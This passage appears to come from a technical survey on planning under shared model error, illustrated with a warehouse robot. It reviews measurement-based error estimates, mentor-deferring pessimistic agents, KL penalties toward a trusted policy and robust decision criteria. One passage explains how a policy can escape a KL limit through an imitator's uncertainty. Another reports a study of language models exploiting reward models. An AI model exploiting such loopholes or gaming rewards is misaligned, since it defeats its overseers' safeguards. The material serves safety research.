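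The estimate therefore needs an outside measurement of true quality, and Afrin and Shihab show that a single noisy one isn't enough. Suppose a sensor rates a delivery 2 points lower than it deserves. If all five ensemble members predicted the delivery's quality correctly, they would all appear to have overrated it by 2. In general, a measurement error of η makes each member's apparent error equal to its true error minus η, so measurement noise looks like an error that the members share and doesn't affect their disagreement.

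A second measurement solves this if its errors are independent of the first. Let e be the error of the ensemble's mean prediction, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two measurements. Multiply the two apparent errors and average over many cases:

E[(e − η₁)(e − η₂)] = E[e²] − E[eη₁] − E[eη₂] + E[η₁η₂]

If all the errors average zero and the measurements' errors are unrelated to each other and to e, the last three terms are zero. This leaves the ensemble's mean squared error, including the part due to errors that every model shares. In simulations where the true mean squared error was 0.625, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of it however noisy the measurements were.

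The method fails if the measurements have the same error as the models. Suppose two inspectors both assume that the new floor grips and rate routes without testing them. Their ratings contain the same overestimate as the models' predictions, so subtracting one from the other removes the error the owner wants to find. The two measurements should therefore work differently. For example, one could count damaged crates and the other could record wheel slip.

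Independent measurements are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges of text from different model families as possible measurements. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

Reliable estimates also need a lot of data. On the maths problems, Afrin and Shihab used the exact answer as one measurement and a learned judge as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the guarantee useless. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. A small average error could also hide one badly overrated action, which is enough to mislead a planner.

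### Deferring to a mentor

The other approach is to be cautious without first locating the error. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that starts with a long list of possible world models and a probability for each, which it updates as it gains experience. To plan, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then looks for the policy with the best worst case over those models. It can also hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator.

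This resembles worst-case planning over an ensemble, except that the list includes models that ordinary training would have no reason to produce. Suppose no cart has driven on the new floor surface. Alongside the true model, the list can contain a pessimistic twin that makes the same predictions until a cart drives on the new surface, and predicts no reward from then on. Both models fit all experience so far equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities has not changed. If the twin started out 1 percent as probable as the true model, it still is. A β just above 99 percent would keep the twin in the set even if the agent had ruled out every other model.

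The agent then avoids the new surface, because driving there ends all reward in the worst case. If the mentor drives there safely, the twin's prediction is wrong and the agent drops the twin. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. They also prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

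The guarantee assumes that the list of models includes the true environment, as well as pessimistic twins of this kind with high enough probabilities. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish the new floor from the old one, driving on the new floor won't look unprecedented, and the agent may not ask for help. No practical computer could run the full agent, which has to consider an enormous number of models. The designer could still use the idea by giving the robot a list of recent changes and requiring an operator to make the first trips after each one.

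### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A simpler form of caution penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. The planner subtracts from its objective a multiple of the relative entropy between the new policy's action probabilities and those of a trusted policy. This would keep the robot off the ramp, whatever the models predict, because the old controller never took loaded carts there. It wouldn't help on the resurfaced aisles, because the old controller drove there every day.

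The designer usually has only a network trained to imitate the trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why staying close to an imitator can fail. In a new situation, a good imitator gives some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including bad ones, because it is uncertain what the trusted person would do.

A limit on a policy's relative entropy from an imitator can look strict and still permit behaviour that the human operator being imitated would never choose. Suppose the imitator assigns a 1 percent probability to the operator driving at full speed from then on, once something unfamiliar happens. A policy that does this has a total relative entropy from the imitator of at most log 100, or about 4.6, no matter how long it continues. Each fast step raises the probability that the imitator assigns to the next one, so later steps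 add less and less to the total. If the real operator would never drive that way, the policy's relative entropy from the operator is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues proved their result for idealised Bayesian imitators. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they considered current systems too weak to show the full failure. They propose instead giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. This removes the 1 percent loophole if at least one plausible model rules the behaviour out.

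Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) go further in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claiming that staying closer to trusted behaviour can make later exploitation worse. They trained three versions of a language model, each at a different level of conservatism, on pairs of answers rated by another AI model. They then trained each version further to earn high scores from three reward models. They measured damage by adding up how far the scores rose above true accuracy on school maths problems over the whole run. The total was 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle and 145.8 at the highest.

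This is weak evidence. Three results would by chance fall in this order one time in six. The score was below true accuracy on the paper's scale for most of training, and the damage measure excludes those periods. The setting that controlled conservatism in the first stage also changed a penalty in the second, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

The proposed explanation, that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, also has problems. The measured variety was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the paper's proof concludes that variety increases with conservatism, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The most cautious conclusion is that a conservative starting point doesn't make later training safe, and that developers should test this directly.

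### Widening the set around all the models

Economists have proposed a criterion for a decision-maker who has several models and suspects that all of them are wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) lets an adversary choose any distribution p over outcomes, including one that matches none of the models. The adversary pays a penalty that depends on the distance from p to the nearest model. With relative entropy, written D(p, q), as the distance, the value of an action is

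min over p of [ Σ p(s)V(s) + θ × min over q ∈ Q of D(p, q) ]

where Q is the set of models. This combines maximin over the models with Hansen and Sargent's penalty. The parameter θ expresses how much the planner trusts the set as a whole. If θ is very large, leaving the set is too expensive for the adversary and the rule becomes maximin over Q. As θ falls, the planner guards against distributions further from every model. If Q contains a single model, only Hansen and Sargent's penalty remains.

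Suppose a trip through the resurfaced aisles is worth 20 if the cart grips and −20 if it skids. Every model in the ensemble estimates the chance of a skid at between 1 and 2 percent, but the true chance is 42.5 percent, so the trip's expected value is 3. The owner could instead pay a porter to carry the crates, for a guaranteed value of 10.

| θ | Chance of a skid that the adversary chooses | Value of the aisles | Choice |
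|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty-free limit (maximin over the models) | 2% | 19.2 | Aisles |
| 20 | 13% | 17.6 | Aisles |
| 10 | 53% | 12.7 | Aisles |
| 8 | 75% | 9.0 | Porter |

The planner chooses the porter once θ falls below about 8.4. Ordinary maximin would never choose the porter, because every model predicts that the aisles are safe. The adversary can change the planner's choice because it can alter the probabilities of outcomes inside each model, rather than only choose among the models' predicted values.

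However, the criterion doesn't identify where the models share an error. An old aisle with an unchanged floor and the same predicted risk would receive the same penalty, so the planner would give up a trip worth more than 19 to avoid an accident that is unlikely there. The criterion favours actions whose worst outcomes are mild, which helps only when the shared errors concern actions that could go badly wrong. Like Hansen and Sargent's penalty, it can't account for skids if every model assigns them zero probability. The old logs also can't show what θ should be.

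### Learning from partial descriptions

A designer can use deliberately incomplete models instead of adding a margin to complete ones. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) let each model assign a convex set of possible outcome distributions to every decision. An adversary can pick any distribution from the set each time, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

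One such model might predict that a loaded cart taking the lift reaches its destination at least 95 percent of the time, and make no prediction about the aisles. If a delivery is worth 10 and a failure is worth 0, the lift guarantees an average of at least 9.5, while the aisles guarantee nothing. If someone then resurfaces the aisles, a complete model would become wrong, but this one remains correct because it never predicted what would happen there.

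The learner starts with many partial descriptions and learns from experience which of them are true. Its regret is the gap between what it earns and the best value that the correct description guarantees. Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on this regret. The bounds don't match exactly, but they determine which classes of descriptions a learner can learn at a power-law rate. The proofs require at least one description in the class to be true, which is much weaker than requiring a complete and accurate model of the warehouse.

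The benchmark is also weaker, since a learner that never tries the aisles has no regret if they are excellent but the correct description doesn't mention them. The theory assumes repeated decisions with real feedback, so it doesn't directly apply to an owner who has only old logs. Appel and Kosoy also don't address how much computation the learner would need.

### What each remedy costs

The table compares the remedies on the two warehouse problems. The logs contain no loaded crossings of the ramp, while the logs for the aisles are plentiful but out of date.

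| Remedy | Unlogged ramp | Resurfaced aisles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the new policy's trips | Corrects the model after trips there | Corrects the model after trips there | Real accidents; 1,000 new attempts in the robot-arm experiments |
| Human comparisons of rollouts | Helps if the false prediction looks wrong | Helps only if people know about the floor | 1,600 answers to repair a small maze model |
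| Hallucination detector | Has to extrapolate | Learned from the old floor | Recordings with known outcomes; lower success on some tasks |
| Two outside measurements | Estimate the average error over sampled trips | Estimate the average error over sampled trips | About 100,000 pairs for a useful guarantee in the one real test |
| Staying close to the old controller | Avoids the ramp | No protection | Any improvement that needs new behaviour |
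| Deferring to a mentor | Mentor makes the first crossings | Works if the robot can detect the new floor | The mentor's time |
| Penalty for distance from all models | Works if the models allow for accidents | Works if the models allow for skids | Safe trips with the same predicted risks |
| Partial descriptions | Make no promise about the ramp | Make no promise about the aisles | Repeated real decisions; opportunities that no description covers |

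General caution can reduce a planner's performance even when it needs no new data. In a test by Upadhyay, a fixed penalty for disagreement lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a simulated walking task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task. Each figure comes from one training run. A penalty that also covers shared errors would have to be larger or apply to more actions.

Gathering evidence can take much less testing if the owner knows where to look. At a skid rate of 42.5 percent, five supervised trips through the resurfaced aisles have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one skid. An operator could make those trips slowly, with a light load that is cheap to replace, but the test must be realistic enough for the cart to skid as it would in normal use. The need for this test would not be apparent from the models' predictions, so the owner needs a record of what has changed since the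 logs ended.
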